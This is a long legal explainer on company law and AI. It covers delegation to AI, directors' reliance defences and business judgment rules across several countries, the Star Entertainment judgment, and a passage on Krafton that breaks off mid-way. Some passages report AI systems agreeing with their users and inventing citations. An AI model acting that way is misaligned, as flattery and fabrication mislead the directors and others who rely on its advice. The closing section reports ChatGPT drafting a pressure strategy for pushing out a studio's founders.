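A board may sometimes adopt an automated process, even though an AI system cannot be a delegate. Companies have let machines make contracts for decades. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the Court of Appeal treated an automatic car park machine as the means by which the company made its offer to drivers, and nobody suggested that the board had delegated anything to the machine.

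Courts have extended this idea to computers. In *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a policy and backdated it to before an accident that the customer had already reported. An American appeal court held the insurer to the policy. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for wrong information from its website's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

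The most careful discussion is in *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange using a program. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case market data ran short. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange cut off the data, and the program sold ether at about 250 times the market rate to customers whose accounts the exchange's own software was closing out. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

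No human on either side knew of the trades as they happened, but the judges had no doubt that contracts existed. They disagreed about how the law of mistake applied. A contract may be void if one party knows that the other is making a fundamental mistake, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to what the programmer knew or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so B2C2 won on this point. Lord Mance dissented, and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on discovering the trades.

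Under this approach, software is a tool the company acts through, like a pen or a telephone, and the relevant state of mind is that of the human who set it up. This suits B2C2's program, which was deterministic, meaning it followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input. It suits a modern AI agent less well, because the people who install one often can't predict what it will do. The trial judge in *Quoine* said that the law might need to develop for artificial intelligence.

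A further difficulty is that these cases are about outsiders. A customer who buys from a website is entitled to treat the sale as the company's act, whether or not anyone inside the company decided to make it. An Australian public law case shows that a computer can produce what looks like a decision when nobody has made one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an official entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that appeared to waive interest on a tax debt. The majority of the court held that the tax office had not decided to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. One judge dissented, partly because so many official decisions now involve automation.

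### What the two views imply

The garden centres use a system that changes plant prices overnight. If the board resolved to "delegate pricing to the system", then on Bell's argument the delegation failed, the board still holds the power to set prices, and nobody with authority chose the prices the system set. If the system is a tool, the board chose those prices when it adopted the system, or the head of sales did by switching it on.

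A customer who buys roses through a company's AI system keeps them whether or not the directors had the power to delegate the sale to it. Australian and British company law protect outsiders who deal with a company in good faith from most defects in its internal authority, and Australia's Electronic Transactions Act provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed an automated system's part in making it. Directors who delegated without the power to do so may still be held responsible for that alone, even if they were careful, whereas if they had the power, a court would ask only whether they used it carefully.

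However, it would be odd if so much depended on the wording of the board's minutes. A board that "adopts an automated pricing system" has done the same thing as one that "delegates pricing" to it. The personhood argument is a correct reading of section 198D, but a competent lawyer could easily draft around it, and it probably won't be the main legal limit on what boards do with AI.

The better limit distinguishes choosing a method from making a decision. A board that installs a pricing system after seeing how it sets prices and how far they can move has made a real decision about pricing. But if the board installs a system to choose which companies to buy, it has not thereby made a decision about any of those companies. Treating the system as a tool does not supply the missing judgment, just as the accountants in *Healey* could not supply the directors' opinion of the accounts. Nor does it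 satisfy a statute that requires the directors themselves to pass a resolution. Delaware law allows a merger's terms to depend on outside facts, which could perhaps include a price calculated by a model, but the board would still have to approve the merger.

Rehana Cassim, a South African company law scholar, argues in *AI Has Arrived in South Africa's Boardrooms* (allAfrica, 2026) that directors should be able to delegate, under proper supervision, to "assisted" AI, which does administrative work, and perhaps to "augmented" AI, which analyses information and recommends a course of action. Cassim argues that they should not be able to delegate to "autonomous" AI, which decides and acts without constant human input, because they would be giving up their responsibilities.

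This is a proposal about what the law should be, and it rightly considers what the system does. But the permitted categories include little that needs permission, because drafting an agenda is not a board decision, and a board that receives a recommendation and then votes has not delegated anything. The ban may also be too wide. Cassim's example of autonomous AI is a system that makes investments within set parameters, and boards routinely let human fund managers do the same. With a small daily limit and a stop button, directors might have more control over the software than over a fund manager.

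### When a human delegate hands the work to AI

Most boards will meet the problem indirectly. They delegate to a manager, who is certainly a person, and the manager uses AI.

The directors' protection under section 190 then depends on how good their grounds were for trusting the manager, including for believing that the manager was "reliable and competent in relation to the power delegated".

Bell asks what those last words mean when the manager relies on AI. The manager might need to be competent at the job, at using AI, or at both. Requiring both seems sensible if AI does a substantial part of the work. An excellent credit analyst who believes everything a chatbot tells her is not competent to approve loans with one. Bell says directors would have to justify their trust in light of what people now know about AI, including its tendency to sound confident, agree with its user and invent facts.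 He adds that the answer will depend on the decision and the system, particularly on whether the system draws on a closed, curated set of data.

He then asks, but does not answer, whether the arrangement becomes in substance a delegation to AI if the manager has "simply used AI to perform the delegated task". If so, section 198D would not permit it and section 190 would give the directors no defence.

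A manager who holds a power delegated by the directors arguably cannot pass it on to an AI system without permission. The common law has long presumed that a delegate needs permission to pass on a power, because the person who gave it was trusting that particular delegate. The British model articles let directors give such permission, while section 198D does not mention it. A manager who handed her signing authority to her brother without permission would be acting outside her powers, and handing it to an AI system seems no better.

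But the presumption always allowed delegates to use clerks for work that involved no discretion. For AI, this suggests asking how much discretion the manager kept. If she reads the system's analysis and decides, she has used the power herself. If she writes firm lending rules and software applies them, she has decided in advance. If the system assesses each case by its own method and she never reviews the results, she is in substance no longer exercising the power.

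Even then, automatically taking away the directors' defence would be harsh. Under section 190, the defence depends on what the directors reasonably believed. They can keep it when a trusted manager turns out to have been stealing, so it would be strange if they lost it because a trusted manager secretly used a chatbot. A court could avoid this result by treating the manager's use of AI as evidence about whether the directors' trust was reasonable, rather than as a separate bar to the defence.

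New Zealand's section 130 puts more weight on what the board does after delegating. Simpson Grierson explains that the board must have believed on reasonable grounds that the delegate would act consistently with directors' duties, and must also have monitored the use of the power "by reasonable methods properly used". A New Zealand board therefore cannot defend itself by proving only that it chose a good manager. If monitoring would have revealed the AI system, not knowing about it counts against the board.

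### A worked example

The board of an Australian company that lends to small builders has authorised its credit manager to approve loans of up to $1 million each. She has 15 years' experience and approves about 30 loans a month, averaging $200,000. In January she sets up an AI agent that reads each application, checks the applicant's accounts, decides whether to lend, sends the contract and releases the money. By March it is approving 300 loans a month, and she reads none of the applications. Forty of the March loans go to shell companies with forged bank statements, and the lender loses $8 million.

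The loans to honest builders are almost certainly binding, because the company let the agent send out contracts in its name and the builders had no reason to doubt them. The company can cancel the fraudulent loans, though by then the money has probably gone.

Whether the manager acted within her authority depends partly on what the board told her to do. If it told her to approve any loan that met a detailed written policy, she can argue that the agent merely applied that policy. If it told her to satisfy herself that each borrower could repay, she did not do so. If the board had directed her not to use AI, or to sign every approval personally, she would have acted outside her authority, because section 198D requires her to follow the board's directions.

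The directors' position depends mostly on what they knew. Suppose first that they knew nothing about the agent and had no reason to suspect it. They had good grounds for thinking the manager competent, and they should be able to rely on section 190 unless a court adopts the strict answer to Bell's question.

That becomes much harder to maintain if the directors saw the monthly figures. Approvals had risen tenfold without any new staff, and a careful director would have asked how. From then on, the directors could not claim to have made proper inquiry, and their belief in the manager no longer rested on reasonable grounds "at all times". In New Zealand they might fail earlier, if they had not arranged to see such figures.

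Now suppose the board approved the agent in advance. The directors can no longer say they merely trusted the manager, since they chose the method themselves, and a court might judge them directly under the duty of care. Their defence would depend on what they did before approving the agent. It would help if they had seen it tested on old applications, including some known frauds, had capped its authority at perhaps $100,000 a loan, and had required somebody independent to check a sample every week.

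The $1 million limit did little to protect the company, because the agent could make bad loans without exceeding it. The limit was adequate for a human manager, who could process only about 30 applications a month and so lend roughly $6 million. The agent lent about $60 million in March under the same limit. A cap of $10 million on total monthly lending would have stopped it after about five days.

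## Is a director protected after following an AI system's advice?

Directors who follow an AI system's advice probably can't use the legal protections for relying on others, unless a competent person vouched for the advice. They may still have the protection for business judgments, provided they considered the advice and had their own reasons for following it.

A reliance defence helps a director accused of trusting a poor source, while the business judgment rule helps one accused of making a poor decision. Both are framed around human advisers, so whether they cover AI advice depends mostly on their exact wording. Britain has neither in statute, but its courts would consider much the same facts when deciding whether a director had taken reasonable care.

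Suppose the board of the garden centres is considering paying $12 million for a smaller rival. An AI system reads the rival's accounts, forecasts that combined profits will rise by a third, and recommends the purchase. The directors approve it, and the company loses money.

### Australia's presumption of reasonable reliance

Under section 189 of the Corporations Act, a director's reliance on advice is presumed reasonable if the advice came from a source listed in the Act and the director relied on it in good faith after independently assessing it.

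The AI system's recommendation fails the first condition if no person endorses it. The nearest category on the list is an expert, which the Act defines as a person whose profession or reputation gives authority to what they say. An AI system can have a reputation, but Bell points out that the expert must be a person who gave or prepared the advice. He cites the scholars Natania Locke and Helen Bird, who think the list may become needlessly restrictive as software produces more of the information that boards use.

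A director can honestly trust a machine, so the good faith requirement can be met. The independent assessment is harder. Bell asks how a director could make one when the data and reasoning behind the advice are unknown and perhaps unknowable. One answer is to assess the advice instead of the system. A director who knows that the rival's busiest shop is about to lose its car park can see that the forecast is too high, without knowing anything about the model. Section 189 supports this approach, because it ties the assessment to the director's knowledge of the company and the complexity of its business, and doesn't mention the adviser's methods. But if the system reports only that the purchase has a 78% chance of success, the director has almost nothing to compare with what she knows.

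Suppose the finance director used the system to write a paper for the board and put her name to it. She is an employee, and the section covers information "given or prepared by" an employee, so the paper probably qualifies even if the software prepared it and she only gave it to the board. The other directors must also have reasonable grounds for thinking her reliable and competent on the subject. Bell thinks this may have to include competence in using AI responsibly. The same difficulty arises with delegates under section 190.

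An outside valuer who runs a model, checks the result against recent sales and signs the report should easily meet these conditions. The position is less clear if the valuer merely forwards a chatbot's answer on the firm's letterhead, although the advice still formally comes from an expert. A director who had no reason to suspect this should keep the presumption, because it depends on what the director reasonably believed, but a director who knew would really have been relying on the chatbot.

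A director who can't use section 189 loses the presumption that their reliance was reasonable, but won't necessarily lose the case. ASIC or the company would still have to prove that relying on the system was careless, and the director could point to any checks made at the time.

### Delaware's protection for relying on others

Section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law is more generous. Directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies to material from "any other person", if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company, or someone acting for it, selected that person with reasonable care.

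A chatbot is not an "other person", however carefully the company chose it. A board might argue instead that output from the company's own system is a company record. That is plausible for a table of last month's sales compiled by software, but much less so for a forecast, which doesn't record anything that has happened.

A director who follows an AI system's advice is more likely to be protected if an officer presents it. Langenbucher (2025) explains in *Ownership and Trust*, a comparison of German and Delaware law, that directors may rely on insiders as long as they do so in good faith. With outside experts, courts strictly review the directors' belief in the expert's competence and how they chose the expert. Reliance on the same AI forecast could therefore face fewer conditions if it came from the finance director than from a consultant.

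*Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985) limits this advantage. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, gave its board a 20-minute talk about an offer to buy the company. The directors later argued that they had relied on his talk as a report under section 141(e), but the Delaware Supreme Court refused to treat it as one because he did not know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing. The court said that directors must show "good faith, not blind, reliance". An officer who passes on an AI recommendation without understanding its basis is in much the same position as Van Gorkom.

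A human expert who used AI can satisfy the section, but shareholders can challenge the directors' reliance in several ways. *Brehm v Eisner* (2000) concerned Disney, whose president left after about 14 months with a payoff that shareholders valued at more than $140 million. The directors had consulted a pay expert before approving his contract. The Delaware Supreme Court said that shareholders could defeat the defence by showing, for example, that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, chose the expert carelessly, or missed something so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said.

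If a board decides to follow its AI system and then hires a consultant to endorse the result, a shareholder can argue that the board never relied on the consultant. Choosing an expert carefully may also come to include asking which parts of the work the expert's firm gives to AI and who checks them.

The Delaware Court of Chancery has limited section 141(e) to disinterested directors in duty of care cases. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, a law firm article, argues against this limit. While the limit stands, a director who owned shares in the rival garden centres could not rely on the section, even if the advice on price was good.

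### Germany's ISION conditions

German law has no statutory reliance defence, but the Federal Court of Justice set out conditions for one in 2011. The management board of ISION, an internet company, had raised capital by a method that the courts later found unlawful. A lawyer on the company's supervisory board had suggested the method, and the lawyer's firm had worked on it. The managers said they had trusted this advice in good faith. The court replied that the managers had to find out what the law required and bore the risk of misunderstanding it.

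Under *ISION*, directors without the necessary legal knowledge can escape blame if they take advice from an independent professional qualified to answer the question. They must give that adviser a full account of the company's circumstances, with the relevant documents, and then check that the answer is plausible. The same court explained in 2015 that directors should check whether the adviser had and used the necessary information, and whether the advice is consistent and answers the questions that would occur to a layperson, but that this check is not a second legal opinion.

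An AI system can satisfy the condition about information, perhaps better than a busy lawyer, because it can read every document the board gives it, but it can't be a qualified professional. Its independence depends partly on the user. Under the 2015 decision, advice is independent if nobody steered the adviser towards a particular result, and Bell warns that AI tends to agree with its user. A director who asks a chatbot to confirm that a structure is lawful is steering it towards that answer.

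The plausibility check is also worse at catching AI errors than human ones. Language models write fluent and consistent text, so an opinion that cites a non-existent judgment may look plausible to someone with no legal training.

A human lawyer who used AI can meet all the conditions if they checked the opinion and give it as their own. It is unsettled whether the board must ask if the lawyer used AI. Newspapers have reported so many citations invented by AI that any layperson might now think to ask.

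### Australia's business judgment rule

The business judgment rule may protect directors even if the reliance defences don't, because it has no list of approved sources. Under section 180(2) of the Corporations Act, directors who make a business judgment meet their duty of care if they:

- make it in good faith and for a proper purpose
- have no material personal interest in the subject
- inform themselves about it to the extent they reasonably believe appropriate
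- rationally believe that the judgment is in the company's best interests

AI makes little difference to the first two conditions, unless a director has a stake in the firm that supplies the system. It causes problems with the other conditions, and with the requirement that the director made a judgment at all.

*ASIC v Rich* (2009) followed the collapse of the telephone company One.Tel. ASIC failed to prove its case, so Justice Austin did not need to apply the rule, but his account of it remains influential. He said that the rule covers only a decision "consciously made so that judgment has actually been exercised", so it does not protect a director who simply neglected a matter. However, he did not require the director's reasoning to be convincing. In *United Petroleum v Herbert Smith Freehills* (2018), a dispute between a fuel company and a law firm, Justice Elliott likewise said that a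 belief can be rational without being objectively reasonable, but that it is not rational if "there was no arguable reasoning process to support it".

A director who votes for the $12 million purchase only because the system recommended it will probably fail this test. Bell calls it "extremely doubtful" that such a director could use the defence. He agrees with Godwin that the rational belief must be the director's own, so good reasoning inside the system would not be enough.

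The director's one respectable argument is that his belief was rational. Under section 180(2), a belief is rational unless no reasonable person in the director's position would hold it, and plenty of reasonable people might believe that buying a rival is a good idea. But he must also have made the judgment and looked into the subject to the extent he reasonably thought appropriate, and it is hard to see how he could have done either without reading the recommendation.

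Suppose another director reads it and notices that the forecast assumes the rival will keep all its customers. She asks the finance director what happens if a fifth of them leave, learns that the purchase would still roughly break even, and votes in favour. She has made a conscious decision for an arguable reason, and the rule should protect her even though the forecast was wrong. She may need a record of what she did, because most Australian authority requires the director to prove the defence.

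### Being properly informed in Delaware and Germany

Delaware courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and a shareholder who disagrees has to prove otherwise.

The shareholders in *Van Gorkom* did so. The directors approved the sale of Trans Union at a meeting that lasted about two hours, without a valuation of the company and without having read the agreement. Although the price was well above the market price and the directors were experienced, the court held that they had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, emphasise that the court objected to how the directors prepared for the decision, not to its substance.

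Trans Union's board could now get an AI-written valuation within a morning. If the directors did not read it, they would know no more about the company's value than they did in 1980. If they read it, asked where its main figures came from and compared it with another source, they would be far better informed than the real board was. They would not need every possible fact. Helleringer and Möslein quote a 1989 Delaware judgment to the effect that deciding how much information to gather is itself a business judgment, though they think courts can still review how the board decided that. They also argue that boards may eventually have to use AI to count as properly informed.

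Delaware directors who blindly follow an AI system's recommendation to make a purchase may lose legal protection for that decision. They may still pay no damages if the company's charter excuses carelessness, but a shareholder who acts early enough could ask a court to stop the purchase.

German law also has a business judgment rule, which protects directors who could reasonably believe that they were acting on appropriate information and for the company's benefit. But the directors have to prove that they met these conditions, and Langenbucher reports that courts have sometimes expected them to gather all available information, which many German scholars think excessive. The rule does not give directors discretion to break the law, so it could not have protected ISION's managers.

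### Do directors have to understand the system?

Many AI systems are black boxes, whose users can't inspect or explain how they produce their outputs. Some German scholars argue that a board abdicates its authority if it bases a decision on such a system, because the directors would be obeying advice they can't examine.

Directors already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't fully follow. Few directors of a mining company could check a geologist's model of an ore body, and few directors of an insurer could redo the actuary's calculations. The law does not require them to. Section 141(e) requires a reasonable belief in the expert's competence, and *ISION* requires a plausibility check that a layperson can carry out.

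But directors have other reasons to trust a geologist, such as her qualifications, her past work and the damage that a careless report would do to her career. They can also question her, and *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) argues that this difference is fundamental. For example, a company might want to predict its share price before it lists on a stock exchange. An analyst would look at comparable companies and estimate how their prices relate to their profits. An AI system might find that the price also varies with the chief executive's looks, the hours of sunshine or the number of coffee shops near the exchange. Some of these patterns will be accidental, and others will stop working when circumstances change. If the system is a black box, the board won't know which patterns it used.

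An explainable system would list the variables and their weights, but directors could still miss a mistake in the training data because the variables may look sensible. A human expert can also explain why a factor should affect the price, and the directors can judge whether that explanation makes sense. Langenbucher concludes that AI resembles neither a calculator nor a human expert, and that the existing rules on experts do not account for the difference.

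Chatbots have weakened part of this argument, because directors can question them for as long as they like and get causal explanations. But these explanations are also generated text and may not describe what produced the recommendation. Human experts also rationalise after the event, but they risk a professional penalty if they give a false explanation.

A company can test an AI system on 200 past acquisitions and count how often it was right, which nobody could ask of a human adviser. If it was right in 170 of them, the directors have an arguable reason to follow its forecast for a new purchase, even if nobody can explain the forecast. The test proves little if the system's training data included the outcomes, or if the new purchase is unlike the old ones, so the directors would have to ask about both.

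### Three proposals for black boxes

Langenbucher's later paper, *Ownership and Trust*, rejects a ban on black boxes. It argues that an AI prediction can be a "known unknown", an uncertainty the board knows about and can weigh like any other. Its example is a drug company that invests in research after the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of certain proteins. The directors need to know how reliable the prediction is, whether scientists can test it, what double-checking would cost, and how much the company stands to gain or lose, but they do not need to know how AlphaFold reached it.

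Langenbucher would have courts look more closely at a decision when the law gives the board less discretion over the subject, and when the board has left more of the decision to outside help. The AlphaFold investment would receive little scrutiny, because it is an ordinary business risk and the directors made most of the decision themselves. A lender's black-box system for approving loans would receive a great deal of scrutiny. Even if the lender removes gender and religion from the data, the system may infer them from first names or what people do on Saturdays. The board can't treat illegal discrimination as a known unknown and weigh the expected fines against the expected profits. An explainable lending system would receive a level of scrutiny between these two.

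The AlphaFold example is favourable because a laboratory can check a protein's shape before the company spends most of the money. The garden centres can't test a forecast of a merger's success without merging. Langenbucher's 2024 essay also includes a harder example, in which an AI system chooses a new board member and the directors accept the choice despite feeling uneasy about the candidate. Langenbucher leaves open whether the directors have really made that decision.

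Helleringer and Möslein would have directors ask whether statistics can solve the problem, rather than make explanation a condition of using AI. AI predictions work best when conditions are stable and relevant data is plentiful. They are a poor guide to an unprecedented political crisis, and of limited use in choosing an executive, where research suggests that about 70% of the variation in later performance remains unexplained. In such cases directors may reasonably rely on experience and intuition. Helleringer and Möslein would train directors to tell these situations apart, partly because studies suggest that people tend to accept AI advice wholesale, especially on questions with many numbers.

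*Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) sets the most demanding standard. It argues that courts defer to directors because the directors make the decisions themselves, so deference makes sense only if AI contributes to their judgment without replacing it. Directors need not read code, but they need "cognitive adequacy", the ability to judge, with help if necessary, whether a system fits the company's aims and legal obligations. They should know where the system's data came from and which questions to ask. The board should also be able to produce evidence such as records of its deliberations, a procedure for reporting strange outputs, and regular reviews of how the company governs its AI.

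Montagnani and Passador describe these expectations as a new reading of existing duties. They go further in their blog post on the same research, *Fiduciary Duties and the Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the AI Act*, where they announce "two novel fiduciary duties" and write that judicial deference "loses its foundation" if directors can't explain how a decision was reached or what assumptions drove it.

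Read literally, the blog post conflicts with Langenbucher's view, since the drug company's directors can't explain AlphaFold's prediction. But the conflict is smaller if the directors have to explain only their own decision. They can explain that completely, even though nobody can explain the prediction, by saying that the system had a good record, a test would cost $2 million, and a successful drug would earn far more.

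This version also fits the existing law best. *Rich* and *United Petroleum* concern the director's reasoning, not the adviser's, and neither contains a rule that would exclude black-box systems. Montagnani and Passador are right that somebody has to be able to challenge the system. But much of the evidence they want is paperwork, which they warn can replace judgment, and a board could keep complete records of meetings at which nobody disagreed with the system.

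The three proposals also differ on how far the law must change. Helleringer and Möslein foresee an "AI judgment rule" that would develop from the duty to be informed. Passador and Montagnani see no need for a separate rule because they think the EU's AI Act already points to the right standards. Langenbucher argues in a 2024 essay that lawyers need a better account of how people make decisions with AI, and should then revise the rules. None of these proposals is law, so a court deciding a case now would rely on the older authorities.

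### Three directors and one recommendation

Three directors of the garden centres receive the same AI recommendation to buy the rival, and all three vote in favour. The first never reads it. The second reads it, checks the main assumptions against the rival's accounts, tries less optimistic figures and writes down why she still supports the purchase. The third sends it with the company's papers to an independent expert, who reaches his own conclusion and signs a report. The director reads the report and questions it.

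The table gives the likely result for each of them under each country's law, assuming they were honest and had no personal interest in the purchase. A director without protection is liable only if somebody proves a breach of duty and a resulting loss, or persuades a court to impose a penalty. The *ISION* row assumes that the dispute is about whether the purchase was lawful, and that the expert is a lawyer.

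| Protection | Adopts it unread | Tests it | Obtains an expert's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 189 (Australia) | No. Software is not a listed source, and the director made no assessment. | Probably not. Her assessment helps, but the source is still software. | Probably, for the expert's advice, if the director assessed it independently. |
| Section 141(e) (Delaware) | No. The reliance was blind, and software is not a person. | Probably not, unless an officer who understood the forecast presented it. | Probably, if the company chose the expert carefully and the director really relied on him. |
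| *ISION* (Germany) | No. | No. She took no advice from a qualified professional. | Probably, if the lawyer was independent and fully informed, and the answer was plausible. |
| Section 180(2) (Australia) | Very probably not. He made no conscious judgment. | Probably, if she can prove what she did and why. | Probably, if the director also formed a view of his own. |
| Business judgment rule (Delaware) | Probably not, if a shareholder proves gross negligence, though the charter may still rule out damages. | Probably. | Probably. |
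| Business judgment rule (Germany) | No. | Probably, if she can prove that her information was appropriate. | Probably, on the same condition, and the expert's report makes it easier to prove. |

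## What have courts said about directors and executives who used AI?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a director liable for breach of duty for relying on AI. The predictions about the three garden centre directors therefore rest mostly on cases about human advisers. Three decisions from 2026 come closest to testing them. In the first, an Australian judge commented on directors' use of AI, although nobody's use of it was in dispute. In the other two, from Delaware and Australia, businesspeople used ChatGPT to plan how to push somebody out of a company, but the courts did not have to decide whether a director had been careless in relying on it.

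### What went wrong at Star Entertainment

Star, a listed Australian casino company, did a lot of business with junkets, firms that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos for a commission. Its largest junket customer, Suncity, had a private gaming room called Salon 95. *Ex-Star boss in breach over 'dysfunctional' culture* (Michael West Media, 2026) reports that people delivered money to the room's service desk in blue cooler bags and that junket staff hid under blankets to avoid the security cameras. Lawyers Weekly reports that a man outside the junket received $45,000 in a plastic bag for a "personal business matter". Star's investigator asked Suncity's staff about the payment three times, but they would not answer or hand over documents.

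Star also misled its bank. Customers were using China UnionPay bank cards to obtain money for gambling, more than $900 million in total according to ASIC. When UnionPay and National Australia Bank asked Star to confirm that nobody was using the cards for gambling, Star sent the bank an inaccurate and misleading email.

ASIC sued eleven directors and executives in December 2022 for breaching their duty of care. Two of the executives admitted breaches and received penalties in February 2025. On 5 March 2026 Justice Lee found two more liable: Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, and Paula Martin, the general counsel and company secretary.

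Bekier and Martin were liable mainly for what they did not tell the board. Bekier was the main channel of information between the managers and the directors. He knew about the suspicious conduct in Salon 95 but did not pass on the details or recommend that Star end its dealings with Suncity. Martin knew much the same, and it was her job to report legal risks to the board. She also played down an internal email that called the cash transactions a "grave concern".

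### Why the non-executive directors won

The claims against all seven non-executive directors failed. ASIC argued that the directors had missed red flags in the managers' papers, but it also argued in the same case that the managers had kept important information from the board. JD Supra's *The Star Decision*, a lawyer's commentary, says this always made a complete win for ASIC unlikely.

Justice Lee made a breach even harder to prove by ruling that ASIC could not rely on what a reasonable director would have done with further information if the actual director did not "know or possess" it. The ruling appears in the judgment's catchwords, the official summary at the start, which the law firm Dundas Lawyers has reprinted as *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)*.

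In a second judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, Lee (2026) warned against treating the result as a compliment to the board. He explained that the claims had failed "given the terms of ASIC's pleaded case", and that the evidence did not generally show vigilant directors with inquiring minds. A differently framed case might have succeeded on similar facts, but ASIC chose not to appeal against this part of the decision.

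The penalties were heavier than those in most of the older Australian cases. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* reports that in June 2026 the court ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing a company for six years. Martin must pay A$400,000 and is banned for seven years, and the two must also pay 45% of ASIC's costs. The executives who had admitted their breaches paid A$180,000 and A$60,000 and were banned for 18 and nine months. Bekier and Martin had argued for similar treatment, and both filed appeals on 14 July 2026.

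### Justice Lee's remarks on AI

AI came into the case through the directors' argument about their board papers. Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance* reports that they said nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before every meeting, especially when some important papers arrived only minutes beforehand. Justice Lee had some sympathy with the complaint. AICD's *AI and board reporting* quotes his description of the board pack growing from "a modest bundle of papers" into "an electronic publishing project", with summaries on top of summaries. But he did not accept the complaint as an excuse, and held, much as the court had in *Healey*, that a board must control the information it receives.

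The judge went on to discuss AI because a director with one evening to read 400 pages will naturally think of using a chatbot. His remarks are at paragraphs 390 to 396 of a 1,959-paragraph judgment, with one more at paragraph 1956.

The judge's remarks on AI are mostly encouraging. The law firm Maddocks reports his observations that Australian boards were cautiously experimenting with AI to support their work, and that nobody could now discuss how information reaches a board without considering it. The New Zealand Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026) reports that he saw "nothing objectionable" in using AI tools to help with board materials. However, AICD's *AI governance* notes his warning that such help must not become an excuse. According to the judgment's catchwords, technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace human judgment".

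He was blunter when he read out his decision in court. Capital Brief, a business news site, reported that he said it was not appropriate to outsource the analysis of board documents to AI tools. Shadow AI Watch, an anonymous website and so a weaker source, reported that he also warned boards against informal, unregulated use of AI and called for formal policies.

"Nothing objectionable" and "not appropriate to outsource" are consistent if the first describes using AI to help with reading and the second describes using it instead of reading. If a director doesn't understand a currency hedge on page 60, asks a chatbot to explain it and then reads the page again, she has used AI for comprehension. But if she asks for the five main points of the pack and reads only those, she has let the software select what she considers, and that selection is part of the judgment even if she thinks hard about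 the five points afterwards.

Many directors will do something in between, such as reading the summary first and then the papers that seem important. It is unclear from the remarks whether that is enough. It probably depends on the subject, because directors can skim a report on office leases more safely than one on money laundering at a casino.

The ruling on missing information would probably not protect a director who relied on an incomplete AI summary of the board pack. Suppose a Star director had put the pack through a chatbot, and the summary had left out a warning about Suncity on page 212. The ruling protects directors from claims based on information they did not "know or possess", and she possessed the whole pack. A court would more likely ask why she had not read page 212 than excuse her for not knowing about the warning.

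No summary tool could have shown the board what Star's managers left out of the papers. A good one might have picked out the warning signs the papers did contain, and perhaps prompted a director to ask for more. Justice Lee later wrote, in a passage quoted in AICD's *Star Entertainment Group*, that governance failures seldom happen because information is entirely absent. More often, somebody sees the danger and does not report it, or nobody asks the obvious question.

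### How much weight the remarks carry

The AI remarks are clearly *obiter dicta*, meaning comments the judge did not need in order to decide the case. ASIC did not accuse anybody at Star of misusing AI, and the events happened mainly between 2018 and early 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Later courts may follow the remarks but do not have to.

Maddocks calls the remarks "general but reliable legal guidance", which is fair if "reliable" means they are a good forecast of how courts will rule. They come from an experienced judge and fit the older cases about human advisers, and Bell has since endorsed much of the judgment. A director would be foolish to ignore them. But they don't create a new duty, and they don't cover what happens to a director who reads only the summary.

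Clayton Utz goes a little further and writes that the duty of care is "personal and non-delegable", so AI cannot replace the director's own judgment. The point about judgment matches the catchwords, but "personal and non-delegable" is the firm's own description of the law. The case did not test that description, because nobody argued that a director had delegated anything to AI.

The appeals may not clarify much about the use of AI either. Bekier and Martin are challenging findings about their own conduct as executives, so the judges can decide the appeals without mentioning AI.

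### Krafton and the ChatGPT plan

In the Delaware case, the court had real AI advice to consider. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Will (2026) decided a dispute about the sale of Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes the underwater survival game *Subnautica*. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio in October 2021 for $500 million and promised an earnout, an extra payment that depends on how well a business does after its sale. Krafton would owe $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million in the studio's best four consecutive quarters, up to a total of $250 million. The sellers would therefore receive the full amount if revenue reached about $150 million.

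A formula like this gives the buyer a reason to delay a successful game until the earnout period ends. The sellers protected themselves by keeping operational control, including over launch dates, for as long as any one of three people still worked at the studio. These were the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and Ted Gill, who ran the business side. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as fraud, intentional dishonesty or a felony.

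In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that *Subnautica 2*, due for an early release that August, would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million. Krafton's analysis valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the studio's purchase and was afraid of looking like a "pushover". He wrote that for a registered director, being a pushover "would even amount to breach of fiduciary ...".

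He began to consider firing the three. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that they would probably still get the earnout if the game met its sales target. She said dismissing them would gain Krafton little and expose it to "lawsuit and reputation risk".

Kim then asked ChatGPT, which replied that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park about the contract and carried on. At ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force, called Project X, to negotiate a cheaper deal or else take over the studio. He also asked what to do if there was no deal, and ChatGPT wrote him a strategy that included:

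- presenting the dispute as one about quality and the trust of fans
- locking down the right to publish on Steam, the online store where the studio sold most of its PC games
- preparing documents for a legal defence
- offering key staff money to stay
- combining legal and financial pressure with friendlier incentives

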